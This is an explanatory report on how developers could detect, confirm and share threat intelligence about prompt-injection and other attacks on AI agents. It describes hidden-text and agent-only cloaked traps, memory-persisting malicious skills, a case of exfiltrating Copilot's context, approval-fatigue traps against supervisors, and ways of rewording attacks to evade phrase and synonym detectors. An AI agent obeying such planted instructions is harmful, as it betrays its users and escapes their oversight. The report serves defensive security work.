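# Sharing threat intelligence about attacks on AI agents between developers

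## What attacks on agents are and what developers could share about them

An AI agent is software that carries out a task by reading outside content and acting through tools, with a language model choosing each step. Agents answer email, compare products, write and run code, and fill in forms on websites. Because they act on what they read, an attacker can steer one without breaking into it. The attacker puts misleading content, called a trap, in a web page, message, file or tool output and waits for an agent to read it. A handful of companies develop the leading agents, many more businesses deploy them, and all of these agents can encounter the same trap. Organisations in conventional cybersecurity have long warned one another about attacks they have met. Sharing warnings about attacks on agents is a newer practice, and it depends on how these attacks work and what developers can report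 about them.

### How an agent works and why it is easy to mislead

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) breaks an agent's work into a loop of six steps. Suppose a user asks an agent to add every meeting mentioned in this week's email to a calendar. The agent receives two prompts, one from its developer (the system prompt) and one from the user. It may fetch background from a database, such as a list of the user's colleagues, and it may reason about a plan. The language model then writes a tool call, which names a tool and the settings to run it with. The mail program runs the call. The results, including the text of the emails, are added to the model's working context, and the loop repeats from the fetching step. Many agents also keep notes between sessions, so text an agent reads in one session can affect what it does in a later one.

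Agents are vulnerable because their working context holds the developer's rules, the user's request and a stranger's email in one running text, with markers between them, whereas a conventional program can take different kinds of input through separate channels. Wang and colleagues class prompts as trusted, tool outputs as untrusted and background databases as something in between, but the model processes them all as a single sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text.

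SQL injection is an older version of this problem. An attacker types database commands into a web form, and the database runs them. Programmers can permanently fix this with queries that keep commands and data apart. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no such fix, because they only predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far and don't separate commands from data. His example is a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview, and the model may treat that line as an order. This is indirect prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in content the agent reads and the agent obeys them as if its user had given them.

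The telephone network once had the same flaw. It carried control signals on the same line as callers' voices, so a whistle could work as a command. According to *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (Schneier on Security, 2024), AT&T fixed this by redesigning the switch and moving commands to a separate channel.

That cure is hard to apply to agents, partly because a useful agent has to take some direction from what it reads. If a user asks it to install a program by following the documentation, it has to follow instructions in the file. Wang and colleagues call such jobs context-dependent tasks. They tested eight defences and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once, and many of the defences that looked good on earlier tests did so by suppressing outside content. David C concludes that prompt injection may never go away entirely, and that designers should limit what a confused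 model is able to do. Those limits can hold even when the model is fooled. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for companies that build the most advanced models, describes one such design, called CaMeL. It turns the user's command into restricted code and tracks where each piece of data came from, so that untrusted text cannot quietly redirect the task. Still, nobody has a patch that fixes the weakness in every agent. New variants will keep coming, which is the main reason news of them has lasting value.

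### Six classes of trap

In March 2026, Franklin, Tomašev and three colleagues at Google DeepMind posted *AI Agent Traps* to SSRN, a preprint server. The paper classifies these attacks, or "traps", by the part of the agent's cycle that each one targets.

Content injection traps target an agent's perception. A web page contains code, labels and comments that people don't see but an agent may read. A recipe page could carry, in text the same colour as the background, an instruction for any agent summarising it to praise the recipe. Verma and Yadav (2025), whose work Franklin and colleagues review, put instructions into the hidden elements of 280 web pages and changed the resulting summaries in 15 to 29 per cent of cases, depending on the model. An attacker's server can also check whether a visitor is an agent and deliver the trap only to agents, so a human investigator who opens the same page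 finds nothing wrong.

Semantic manipulation traps target an agent's reasoning and need not contain instructions. For example, a kettle maker that describes its product as the industry standard in every paragraph may bias an agent comparing kettles, because language models are susceptible to framing much as people are. A trap without instructions is not indirect prompt injection, and a filter that looks for hidden instructions will not detect it.

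Cognitive state traps target an agent's memory and learning. If somebody edits a company wiki to say, falsely, that the canteen closes at two, an agent that consults the wiki will repeat this as fact to everyone who asks until a person corrects the page. Franklin and colleagues cite experiments in which adding a handful of carefully written documents to a large knowledge base reliably changed the answers to chosen questions.

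Behavioural control traps are explicit commands to act. For example, an email might ask the recipient's assistant to forward passwords to an outside address. Measured success rates vary widely between set-ups. In the studies that Franklin and colleagues collect, Shapira and colleagues (2025) reported success rates above 80 per cent against five web agents with broad access to the user's computer, while Alizadeh and colleagues (2025) averaged around 20 per cent with simple injections in simulated banking tasks. Neither figure measures how vulnerable agents are in general.

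Systemic traps exploit many agents at once. For example, a false report of an empty road could send every navigation agent down it at the same time. A similar attack has already worked on ordinary navigation apps, where fake "ghost riders" steered drivers into a single chokepoint. Another kind of systemic trap splits a payload (the exact text, image or file that carries an attack) into fragments that look harmless separately but become harmful when cooperating agents combine them.

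Finally, human-in-the-loop traps use the agent to manipulate the person supervising it. A document might lead an agent to request approval for forty trivial formatting changes, one at a time, so that the user approves a harmful forty-first request without reading it.

The paper by Franklin and his colleagues describes systemic and human-in-the-loop traps as a "more theoretical" attack surface, and the split-payload trap as more hypothetical still. Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, but the paper's more careful wording is the better guide. Content injection and behavioural control are the better-understood threats, so reports about them are the most likely early material for sharing.

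Franklin and colleagues doubt that hardening agents one by one will be enough, so they also propose changes to the web as a whole. Web standards could let a site declare which content it intends for AI systems, and protocols could verify the declaration. Reputation systems could score a domain by its history of hosting malicious content. Agents could have to give citations that users can check, which would help trace a bad answer to its source. The proposals do not include an exchange, meaning an organisation or technical service through which members send and receive reports of attacks. But someone has to collect sightings of malicious pages to produce a reputation score, and a score based on one developer's sightings will miss pages that only other developers have found.

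### Four kinds of information worth sharing

Threat intelligence is knowledge about attackers and their methods that a defender can act on. For agents, it comes in at least four forms, and a single case can supply all of them. Franklin and colleagues recount a case described by Reddy and Gujral (2025), in which one crafted email got past the internal classifiers of Microsoft's M365 Copilot, an office assistant, and made it send its entire privileged context to a Teams endpoint the attacker controlled.

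A report of a flaw in one product lets that product's developer fix it. In this case, Microsoft would learn that Copilot's classifiers let this kind of email through and that the assistant could send the data out. Other developers learn less from such a report unless they have made the same design choice.

An indicator is a concrete trace that software can match automatically, such as the address of the attacker's endpoint or a hash of the email (a short fingerprint computed from its contents). Any developer could search its logs for either within minutes, but an attacker can change them just as quickly. Phrases are even weaker indicators. David C warns against defences that block known bad wording, because there are infinitely many ways to rephrase an attack.

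A description of the technique explains how the attack works in terms that apply to many payloads. Here, roughly, an outsider disguises a message as legitimate guidance to an assistant that can both read private data and send data out. That description still applies if the attacker changes the wording, language or address. It also takes more judgement to write, because somebody has to decide which details matter.

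*Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviews 98 sources and counts 284 distinct attacks. Under its rules, a new wording or a different victim model does not make a new attack. Malicious instructions in a web page, an email, a document and a tool output can all count as one attack if they exploit the same confusion of instructions with data. Two attacks in the same file count separately if one relies on the model following text and the other relies on code running. These rules are a workable way to tell a technique from its payloads, and an exchange without some such test would fill up with duplicates.

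An account of an incident or near miss records what happened: the task, the agent's permissions, the path of the attack, the damage, and whatever stopped it. A near miss is an attack or failure that a safeguard stopped or that did no harm by luck. Near misses are easy to discard but may be the most useful cases to keep because, as David C points out, an attacker will probably have to refine an attack before it works, and failed tool calls can reveal the early attempts. The account also has to cover enough time, since Truong-Le and colleagues found that malicious content is often planted in one component and activated later in another. For example, a log of an agent's bad action on Friday may not include the malicious note that entered its memory on Monday.

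In all four forms, the agent is the target. The Frontier Model Forum treats attackers' use of agents as a separate problem, although some sharing schemes cover both.

### Who can see what

The Frontier Model Forum divides responsibility for agent security among developers, deployers, tool providers, the sites and services that agents visit, and users. Researchers and governments also hold evidence. The table shows what each group can typically see, inferred from what it controls.

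| Party | What it can usually see | What it usually cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| Developer of the model or agent | Traffic to its own service; results of its own attack tests | Consequences inside a deployer's systems; traffic to rival products |
| Deployer | Its own logs of tool calls, the data involved and any damage | The model's internal workings; whether other businesses met the same trap |
| Tool provider | Calls to its tool from many different agents | The user's request and the rest of the agent's context |
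| Website operator | Content on its pages, including what visitors post there; visits by automated systems | What an agent did after it left |
| Researcher | Attacks in test settings and on public pages | Live traffic in commercial products |
| Government agency | Models that it tests; reports from victims; its own intelligence | Company logs, unless a company hands them over |

Users often see the least. They know that a payment went wrong or a summary was odd, but they can't easily connect it to a page the agent read an hour earlier.

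The US government relies heavily on companies' goodwill to learn about attacks on agents. TechTarget's *News brief* reported that a centre at NIST, the US standards agency, would evaluate models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, under partnerships that also allow them to exchange information. Testing a model before release shows how it might fail, but doesn't show which traps attackers are using. The same brief reported that the White House cyber office had asked large technology companies about information sharing, among other topics, and that some were hesitant to hand over sensitive material.

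Developers have reason to share what they find because each sees only the attacks on its own products, while an attacker who plants a trap once on a popular page can reach every agent that reads it, whoever built the agent. Without a warning, each developer whose agents meet the trap has to investigate it from scratch. Warnings help only to the extent that different products have the same weaknesses, and there is some sign that they do. *It's a TRAP! Task-redirecting agent persuasion benchmark for web agents* (Korgul, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models and found all of them susceptible, in 25 per cent of tasks on average, ranging from 13 per cent for GPT-5 to 43 per cent for DeepSeek-R1.

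### What the Five Eyes agencies recommend

Governments have begun to make the same case. On 1 May 2026, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the US National Security Agency released joint guidance on agents with the national cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, the other members of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (CISA, 2026).

People often quote a ranking from OWASP, a non-profit for software security, which puts prompt injection first on its list of risks for applications that use language models. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), does not rank prompt injection against other dangers. It describes prompt injection as a weakness that agents inherit from language models, notes that web search and other outside data make indirect prompt injection possible, and mentions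 it again among the ways attackers can manipulate an agent's behaviour. It uses the phrase "a key concern" only for privileges, meaning what an agent has permission to do. The two risks are connected because an injected instruction can do no more than the agent's permissions allow.

The agencies write that threat intelligence for agents is still evolving, which can leave significant security gaps. In their view, OWASP's list and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, focus on language models, while industry reports focus on the misuse of platforms, so attacks specific to agents may go unrecorded. However, the guidance's reading list includes a newer OWASP list for agents. The agencies advise organisations to work with major AI developers and governments to compile and maintain threat information, agree on shared categories across industries, and track malicious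 actors and techniques over time. They cite CISA's *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* as a model for how to collaborate.

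## Finding and confirming new attacks

Logs, scans and hired attackers each turn up different kinds of attacks on AI agents. Much of what people have found on the open web so far looks like a joke or a protest by site owners against AI systems reading their site, so each finding needs to be checked before anyone shares it with other developers.

### Logs, decoys and hired attackers

The most direct evidence is in the logs of deployed agents, which record what an agent read and which tools it then called. Logs cover places that outside researchers can't search, such as private email, and they capture traps that a server shows only to agents. Gavish (2026) points out in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that an injection may work without any input from the user. The user then has little to report, so the logs are sometimes the only trace of the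 attack.

Attacks that resemble ordinary work are much harder to find in logs. If a seller's loaded wording persuades a shopping agent to pick the more expensive kettle, the log contains only a normal-looking search, product page and purchase. Only the developer and the deployer can read these logs.

Decoys let outsiders collect some of the same evidence. A defender runs an agent that nobody depends on, gives it fake passwords and sends it to suspicious pages. If somebody later tries one of the passwords, the defender knows that an attack worked. In *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used this method on add-ons for coding agents, planting fake keys in the test machines and watching for attempts to send them out. Almost anyone can run a decoy, but it finds only the attacks it encounters, and an attacker who recognises it can show it a harmless page.

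A decoy page holds a harmless instruction that only an AI system would follow, so site owners can tell from the response whether a visitor is an AI. Many site owners already do this. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found about 3,000 prompts meant to identify AI bots. A decoy page can show that an agent obeys planted text, but not who is planting harmful text elsewhere. It also adds to the harmless prompts that researchers have to sort through when they scan the web for malicious ones.

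Developers also pay people to attack their products. Google, for example, has internal red teams (staff who attack the company's own systems) and a reward programme for outside researchers. A paid bug report usually includes a working demonstration, which saves the developer a lot of effort. However, researchers favour products that offer good rewards and legal protection, so products without a programme get less attention.

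In a red-team competition, an organiser such as a developer, university or government institute invites many people to attack the same agents and rewards those who succeed. The organiser gets many working attacks under comparable conditions, but the contestants pursue goals that it chose, often in a simulated environment. The results are therefore good evidence of which attacks could work, but weak evidence of what criminals are doing. Criminals may not be using the techniques that researchers publish. When Google searched the web, it found little sign of the data-stealing prompts that security researchers had published in 2025. A developer who hears about such a technique from a researcher may have some time to prepare before criminals adopt it.

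### What scans of the web have found

Outsiders can most easily look for new attacks on the public web. Google's threat intelligence teams searched Common Crawl, a public archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Software first picked out pages containing stock phrases from known injections. Most matches came from research papers, blog posts and security articles about prompt injection, so the teams used Gemini, Google's language model, to check whether the suspicious text belonged to the page or looked out of place. People then reviewed the results.

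Google sorted what remained into six classes: harmless pranks, helpful guidance for AI summaries, attempts to sway search results, attempts to deter AI agents, data theft, and destruction. It published no count for each class, so readers can't calculate the harmful share. It reported only a few injections aimed at stealing data, and its example was a site owner's experiment. The destructive ones, which told an assistant to delete the user's files, seemed unlikely to succeed. Even so, detections in the malicious category rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026, though Google gave no starting number, so the increase could be a few pages or a few thousand.

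In March 2026, Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported more alarming findings from its own detection data. It identified 22 techniques for building payloads. Some hide text from people, for instance by setting the font size to zero. Others hide it from scanners by splitting a command across several parts of a page or having a script write the text after a delay.

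Unit 42's main example, first reported in December 2025, was a page selling military glasses with a fake discount. The page contained 24 injection attempts, all meant to make an AI ad reviewer approve the scam. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported malicious injection aimed at an AI ad reviewer, but it knew of no confirmed case in which such an attack had succeeded against a deployed ad reviewer.

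The most common aim in Unit 42's data was to make a model produce irrelevant output, at 28.6 per cent. Data destruction accounted for 14.2 per cent and getting past content moderation for 9.5 per cent. Unit 42 gave these shares without a total page count. It also described twelve further cases in detail, rating three critical, five high, two medium and two low.

Unit 42 rated eight of the twelve cases as serious based on what the attacker asked for, because it had limited visibility into which techniques succeed. One of the three critical cases is a hidden instruction for an AI system to delete its database. Google's teams saw similar commands and took most of them for experiments or pranks. Both readings are defensible, because such an instruction will do nothing to almost every agent that reads it but could do great damage to a badly built agent with control of a database.

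*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, by Sewani at the security company Forcepoint, describes ten payloads from live sites. Two are meant to obtain money, and one of these gives an agent the steps for sending $5,000 through PayPal. One is meant to delete files, one to obtain a secret key, and one to send the agent to a site's administration page. Two are meant to make a model refuse to answer, two to promote a site or its owner, and one, which uses a stock template, to distort the model's output.

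Some of the ten payloads that Sewani treats as weapons read more like jokes. One tells the model to write a poem about corn, another tells it to keep inserting the word "cows", and a third is labeled "AI funnies". The payload that asks for a key also tells the model not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle. The PayPal site is also on Unit 42's list, so adding the two companies' finds together would count it twice.

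Khodayari and colleagues provide the best counts. They searched 1.2 billion pages, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 snapshot, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and confirmed 12,075 of them as injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one in every 124,000 searched. Two services that catalogue internet-connected machines supplied more, bringing the total to 15,387.

Few of these injections look criminal. About 4,000 were meant to protect a site's data, 3,000 to spot bots and 1,500 to manipulate a reputation. In the Common Crawl portion, site operators planted 81 per cent of the injections on their own sites, and 2 per cent came from visitors' comments. The most common template, with 3,504 copies, is a request for the model to produce random numbers. People copy jokes and protests from each other, so templates shared between sites may not be the sign of organised tooling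 that Sewani suggests. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates covered 95 per cent of all cases, most of them with no obvious criminal purpose.

Most of these injections also fail. In 5,200 trials, Khodayari and colleagues had 13 models summarise pages containing injections. Smaller models given the page as plain text had the highest compliance rate, 8 per cent. When the page kept its structure, which distinguishes headings from hidden comments, compliance fell to between 0.2 and 1.1 per cent.

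None of these studies gives a reliable count of harmful traps, but together they suggest that harmful ones are a minority and mostly crude, with some exceptions. The security company Zscaler documented two real campaigns, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*. One posed as software documentation to run a payment scam, and the other impersonated a cryptocurrency service. In both, the attackers first pushed their sites up the search results so that agents were more likely to find them, which pranksters rarely do.

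A small team can run a scan like this one, which took Khodayari and colleagues about four weeks on 50 parallel workers, but only a company with a large security business has detection data like Unit 42's. Neither method finds every attack. A phrase search misses traps that use unfamiliar wording or, like the kettle seller's, contain no instructions. Common Crawl leaves out pages behind a login and most social media. It also stores the page that a server sent to Common Crawl's crawler, which may differ from the page an agent would have received.

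### Malicious skills and the figure of 1,184

Agent marketplaces are smaller than the web but have a much higher density of attacks. They distribute skills, which are packages of written instructions and scripts that give an agent a new ability. ClawHub is the marketplace for OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent. In January 2026, anyone could publish a skill on ClawHub if they had an account at least a week old on GitHub, a code-sharing site.

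Reports of this episode often cite a figure of up to 1,184 malicious skills, which comes from *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy. Antiy searched ClawHub's historical repository and, as of 5 February 2026, had found 1,184 malicious packages, including ones that ClawHub had already removed. It dates the first to 27 January and the start of mass uploading to 31 January. Twelve accounts published all the packages, and two of those accounts published 1,067. The figure is therefore a fair count of packages but a very poor guide to how many attackers or techniques were involved.

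Other researchers got different numbers because they counted different things. Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the start of February and found 341 malicious ones, 335 of them apparently from a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. By 16 February it had found 824, and the marketplace had grown to more than 10,700 skills. *Technical Report* (2026) confirmed 76 malicious skills by hand from a historical copy of ClawHub. It counted each skill once, however many versions existed, and its researchers did not have time to review everything their detectors flagged.

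Three more studies looked beyond ClawHub. Liu and colleagues confirmed 157 malicious skills in two community registries and found that one actor had produced more than half of them. *MalSkills* (2026) confirmed 400 across seven registries. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) counted 82 skills that hid a harmful payload behind a legitimate-looking function. It grouped openly labelled malware and security-testing tools separately.

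| Count | What it covers | Malicious skills |
|---|---|---|
| Koi, start of February 2026 | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| Antiy, 5 February 2026 | Packages in ClawHub's historical repository, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi, 16 February 2026 | ClawHub after it passed 10,700 skills | 824 |
| *Technical Report* | A historical copy of ClawHub; only skills confirmed by hand | 76 |
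| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two other registries | 157 |
| *MalSkills* | A large collection from seven registries | 400 |
| *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* | 134,934 skills from three marketplaces | 82 hidden |

Most of the ClawHub attacks did not depend on fooling an agent. Typically, the skill's documentation told the user to first install a "helper" program, which stole passwords and cryptocurrency keys. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and concluded that most were familiar software supply-chain abuse in a new setting and that they came from a few large campaigns.

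A few skills did exploit the agent itself. One, called project-init, made every later session of the agent fetch and run the attacker's code, even if the user never used the skill again. Another rewrote the agent's own prompt to give it a new identity and new goals. A developer would learn more about attacks on agents from these few than from hundreds of copies of the fake helper.

Anyone can scan a marketplace, since its skills are public, but the scan will miss skills that people share privately. It can also miss malicious skills that are no longer listed. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), which surveyed two marketplaces in December 2025, warns that malicious skills are more likely than others to have disappeared before a scan. Antiy partly avoided this problem by using the historical repository.

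Several groups noticed the campaign at about the same time. The Hacker News (2026) reported that another group, OpenSourceMalware, had flagged it and found that the skills shared a control server. ClawHub then let users report skills and automatically hid any skill that three people had reported, a rule that makes false reports tempting. It later added automatic scanning. Between February and May 2026, Unit 42 still found five malicious skills that the marketplace had not blocked.

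### Confirming a find

When a scan or log turns up a suspicious page, an investigator should first save it, because the owner can change or delete it within minutes. Saving only the visible text can miss the attack. Khodayari and colleagues found that more than half of the injections planted by site operators were in HTTP headers, which a server sends along with a page but a browser doesn't display. Unit 42 found text that a script assembles only after the page has loaded, and text drawn as part of an image. The investigator should therefore keep the raw response with its headers, the page after its scripts have run, and a screenshot. It also helps to request the page twice, once as an ordinary browser and once as an agent, in case the server treats them differently.

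Someone then has to decide whether the text is an attack or a discussion of one. Khodayari and colleagues asked whether it functions as an instruction to an automated reader or only quotes or explains one. Two reviewers divided the matches between them and cross-checked a sample of 200 from each reviewer's share. The distinction isn't always clear, because an agent may obey a payload that an article only quotes. Unit 42's post begins with a note asking AI agents not to follow the commands reproduced in it. A scanner might flag that note too, since it is itself an instruction to AI readers.

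The investigator next replays the attack by giving the saved page to an agent with no real accounts or data, on a machine that records what the agent tries to do. Gibney, in *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*, followed two rules worth copying. He ran ordinary emails as well as injected ones, so he could attribute a change in behaviour to the injection, and he wrote down beforehand what would count as success. His summariser had no defences, so the result shows that the payload could work, but not that it would get past a commercial product's defences.

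Liu and colleagues did this on a much larger scale. They flagged 4,287 of 98,380 skills as suspicious and ran each one in a container, a sealed-off software environment, while monitoring its files and network connections. In these tests, 762 did something suspicious, such as contacting an undocumented address. Two of the researchers examined these by hand and confirmed that 157, about one in five, were malicious. The registries later removed all 157, which Liu and colleagues regard as independent support for their findings. That support is fairly weak, because a registry may well remove whatever a credible researcher reports.

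A single replay is weak evidence, because the same model can obey an instruction on one run and ignore it on the next. Liu and colleagues ran each skill three to five times with different inputs. That may be enough for a script that always does the same thing, but it is too few for an instruction that works only occasionally. If a payload succeeds on 8 per cent of runs, five runs have only a 34 per cent chance of catching it. An investigator would need 36 runs for a 95 per cent chance. Time limits can also hide an attack. The containers stopped after 60 seconds, so a payload that waited two minutes would have looked harmless.

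The investigator should also test the attack on other models, since other developers will want to know whether their products are at risk. How each agent prepares a page matters as much as which model it uses. In the trials by Khodayari and colleagues, preserving the page's structure cut compliance to a fraction of its peak. A report that a model "resisted" a trap is hard to use unless it also includes the format in which the model received the page.

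Variants of an attack need to be grouped before anyone counts or shares them. Truong-Le and colleagues don't treat new wording alone as a new attack, and that rule works well here. Khodayari and colleagues first matched prompts by their wording, which reduced 15,387 injections to 363 templates, and then grouped them by meaning. Without grouping, a developer could receive thousands of alerts about random numbers and overlook the one about payments.

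Finally, the investigator rates how serious the attack is. Unit 42's scale has four levels: low for nuisances, medium for biased results in matters such as hiring, high for fraud, and critical for destroyed data, leaked secrets and crashed systems. The scale is easy to apply, but it measures only what the attacker wanted, and the damage also depends on the agent's permissions. The investigator would do better to record two ratings, one for the aim and one for the effect seen in replay, along with the test agent's permissions. A developer could then judge the danger to its own product.

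### Why most alarms are false

Scans raise so many false alarms mainly because traps are rare. In an example with invented numbers, a scan covers 10 million pages, and 1 in 20,000 holds a trap, which makes 500 traps. A detector that catches 95 per cent of traps and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of clean pages would flag 475 traps and about 10,000 clean pages.

It catches 475 traps. But there are almost 10 million clean pages, and 0.1 per cent of those is about 10,000. So the detector flags about 10,475 pages in total, and its precision, the share of flagged pages that really hold a trap, is only about 4.5 per cent:

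475 ÷ (475 + 10,000) ≈ 0.045

If a second check, such as a replay, keeps 90 per cent of the remaining real traps and only 1 per cent of the remaining false alarms, about 428 traps and 100 false alarms are left, and precision rises to about 81 per cent. But the two checks together miss 72 of the original 500 traps.

The result depends heavily on how common traps are. If they were as rare as the injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed, at one page in 124,000, the same 10 million pages would hold only about 81. The first check would then have a precision of less than 1 per cent, and the second would raise it to only about 41 per cent. The same effect appeared in *MalSkills*, whose detector did better on a test set with equal numbers of malicious and harmless skills than on real registries, where 400 of the 620 skills it flagged (65 per cent) proved to be malicious.

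The example also assumes that the second check makes different mistakes from the first, which may be optimistic. A phrase search can wrongly flag a security article that quotes an attack, and a language model that reads the same words can make the same mistake. A replay that records what an agent does is a more independent test, but slower. A second check is still worthwhile. If a person needed five minutes to review each flagged page, the first detector alone would create about 870 hours of work, and the two checks together would leave about 44.

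## Describing an attack so that another developer can use it

After confirming an attack on an agent, an investigator has to describe it in a form that other developers can use. The main choice is how abstract to make the description, which can range from an exact copy of the payload to a general account of the technique.

### From exact copies to techniques

Suppose a page selling kettles hides an instruction for shopping agents to add a paid warranty to every order. A developer can describe this attack most concretely by giving the instruction's exact text, a hash of that text or the page's address. These indicators rarely cause false alarms, but the attacker can defeat them by moving the page or changing a single character.

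Similarity hashes, used in malware analysis, give similar files similar fingerprints, so they can match files despite small edits. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) suggests using them to find altered copies of malicious models and datasets. They might also catch lightly edited skills, though a short hidden instruction gives them less to compare.

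A phrase pattern matches any text that contains certain words in a certain order, so the attacker has to reword the trap to evade it. Munirathinam (2026, *Beyond Pattern Matching*) tested the phrase patterns of prompt-shield, an open-source detector, on 8,276 attacks from three published test sets. The patterns caught more than 90 per cent of the attacks that openly told a model to ignore its instructions, but only 35 to 45 per cent of subtler injections without such wording.

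A detector can also compare the meaning of a text with that of known attacks, usually by converting both into lists of numbers and measuring how close they are. Another of prompt-shield's detectors partly does this by lining a text up with known attacks word by word and counting synonyms as near matches. In a small test it caught 19 of 20 attacks, but it caught none of 20 after an attacker who knew its synonym table reworded them. It also raised false alarms from 3 to 13 on 339 harmless prompts with attack-like vocabulary. Traps are so rare on the open web that an increase of that size could make the real ones hard to find among the false alarms.

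The most abstract description gives only the technique, such as a page telling automated buyers that the checkout rules require them to buy an optional extra. An attacker needs a different plan to evade a defence against this technique, but software cannot directly match pages against such a description.

David Bianco's "pyramid of pain" ranks indicators by how much trouble attackers have when defenders act on them, with hashes at the bottom and attackers' methods at the top. The lower-level indicators are probably even less useful to defenders for attacks on agents than for malware, since rewording a sentence is easier than rewriting a program.

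| Description | What the attacker has to change | What the receiver has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Exact text, hash or web address | One character, or the address | Look it up in a list |
| Phrase pattern | The wording | Run a text search and review some false alarms |
| Similarity of meaning | What the text appears to ask for | Run a model on every page, choose a threshold and review the false alarms |
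| Technique | The way the attack works | Write rules or tests for its own product |

A report can include several kinds of detail about an attack. The address of the malicious page lets other developers block it immediately, and a description of the technique helps them prepare for other pages that use it.

### Naming the technique

Two developers may describe the same technique in different words without noticing that their reports match. MITRE ATLAS reduces this problem by giving each technique a name and a number. It follows the structure of ATT&CK, MITRE's older catalogue of conventional attacks, and groups techniques by the attacker's aim at each stage, such as getting in, staying in or stealing data. Krawczyk and colleagues rate ATLAS and the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, as the two most mature sources of threat information about AI.

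PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that reproduces ATLAS material, lists indirect prompt injection as AML.T0051.001. The number makes a report easy to find, but it would apply to both a hidden request for a poem about corn and a hidden order to send money. A report therefore also needs a sentence or two on how the hidden instruction gets the agent to comply and what the attacker wants.

One attack can also involve several techniques. PromptRiskDB describes a demonstration from February 2026 in which the security company HiddenLayer used a web page to make OpenClaw run a script. The script planted instructions in the agent's later system prompts, so the attacker could keep sending it commands. A report that gave only a single number for the injection would omit this lasting control, which is the more dangerous part. The site labels this case an exercise, and other reports should label exercises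 too, because readers need to know whether a criminal or a researcher carried out the attack.

A record can also state how far an attack got. Writers for Lawfare propose a "promptware kill chain" of seven steps, which starts when the payload enters the AI system. A developer could use a shared scale like this to distinguish a trap that an agent only read from one that led to a theft.

### Rules that match prompts

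Malware analysts often share detection rules in a language called YARA. A YARA rule lists pieces of text or code and states which ones a file must contain to match. NOVA, an open-source tool, applies the same idea to prompts. A NOVA rule can combine keywords, a phrase that the text must resemble in meaning, and a question about the text for a language model to answer. A rule for the kettle page might look for the word "warranty" and then ask a model whether the text tells an automated buyer to add something the customer didn't request.

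How easily attackers can evade a rule depends partly on how it combines these checks. dogesec, a threat-intelligence company, gives an example NOVA rule that detects requests for a program that takes commands over a network. The rule can match only text that contains the word "socket", whatever the text means, so an attacker who wrote "network connection" instead would get past it. dogesec nonetheless expects NOVA rules to keep working when attackers reword a prompt. Requiring the keyword probably reduces cost and false alarms, but it also makes the rule as easy to evade as a phrase pattern.

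Rules that rely on a model can also give different results when two developers run them with different models. The sender should therefore name the model it used and include examples of text that the rule should and should not flag. NOVA's developers warn users to expect bugs and incomplete features.

NOVA checks text, so it can't detect a trap that reaches the agent in a form the rule's author didn't foresee. A rule about the agent's behaviour can catch such a trap, for example by flagging any order containing an item that the user never mentioned. This rule would work however the trap was worded, but each developer would have to adapt it to its own tools and logs.

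### Sending records between organisations

Security teams already exchange warnings about conventional attacks in a format called STIX, often over the TAXII protocol. The standards body OASIS approved version 2.1 of both in June 2021 (OASIS, 2021). A STIX record is a set of linked objects. One object might hold a web address, another an indicator with instructions for matching that address, and a third the attack technique. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, a TAXII server delivers records over HTTPS, an encrypted web connection, and can group them for a particular set of trusted members. TAXII can also carry formats other than STIX, according to OASIS's *Invitation to comment on #TAXII v2.1*, so an exchange could use it to send both alerts and test files.

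STIX can already hold the kettle page's address, but it has no standard object for text given to a language model. In an earlier post, dogesec proposed a custom object that holds only the prompt. A separate indicator holds the analyst's judgement: the suspected aim, a confidence score and a link to an ATLAS technique. The separation is sensible because the same prompt may be harmless in one system and dangerous in another, and because an analyst can revise the judgement without changing the evidence. However, dogesec acknowledges that STIX still has no easy way to express what the targeted system can do. Custom objects also help only receivers whose software recognises them.

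The indicator in that post matched one exact sentence. In its follow-up, dogesec replaced the exact match with a NOVA rule, which can be included in a STIX object but needs separate software to run it. Filigran offers a connector that imports records from PromptIntel, a shared database of hostile prompts, into the threat-intelligence platform OpenCTI. The connector creates an exact-match indicator for every prompt, plus a NOVA indicator if the record includes a rule.

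Converting records between formats can distort them. dogesec's design copies PromptIntel's average user rating into STIX's confidence field. Its sample record has no ratings, so the average is zero, and a receiver could conclude that the analyst had no confidence in the report. The same record has a severity of "medium", while the rule inside it has "high". The sample is also a request that a person types to make a model write malicious code, not a trap for an agent, so a developer who imports the whole database will need to separate attacks on agents from attempts to misuse models.

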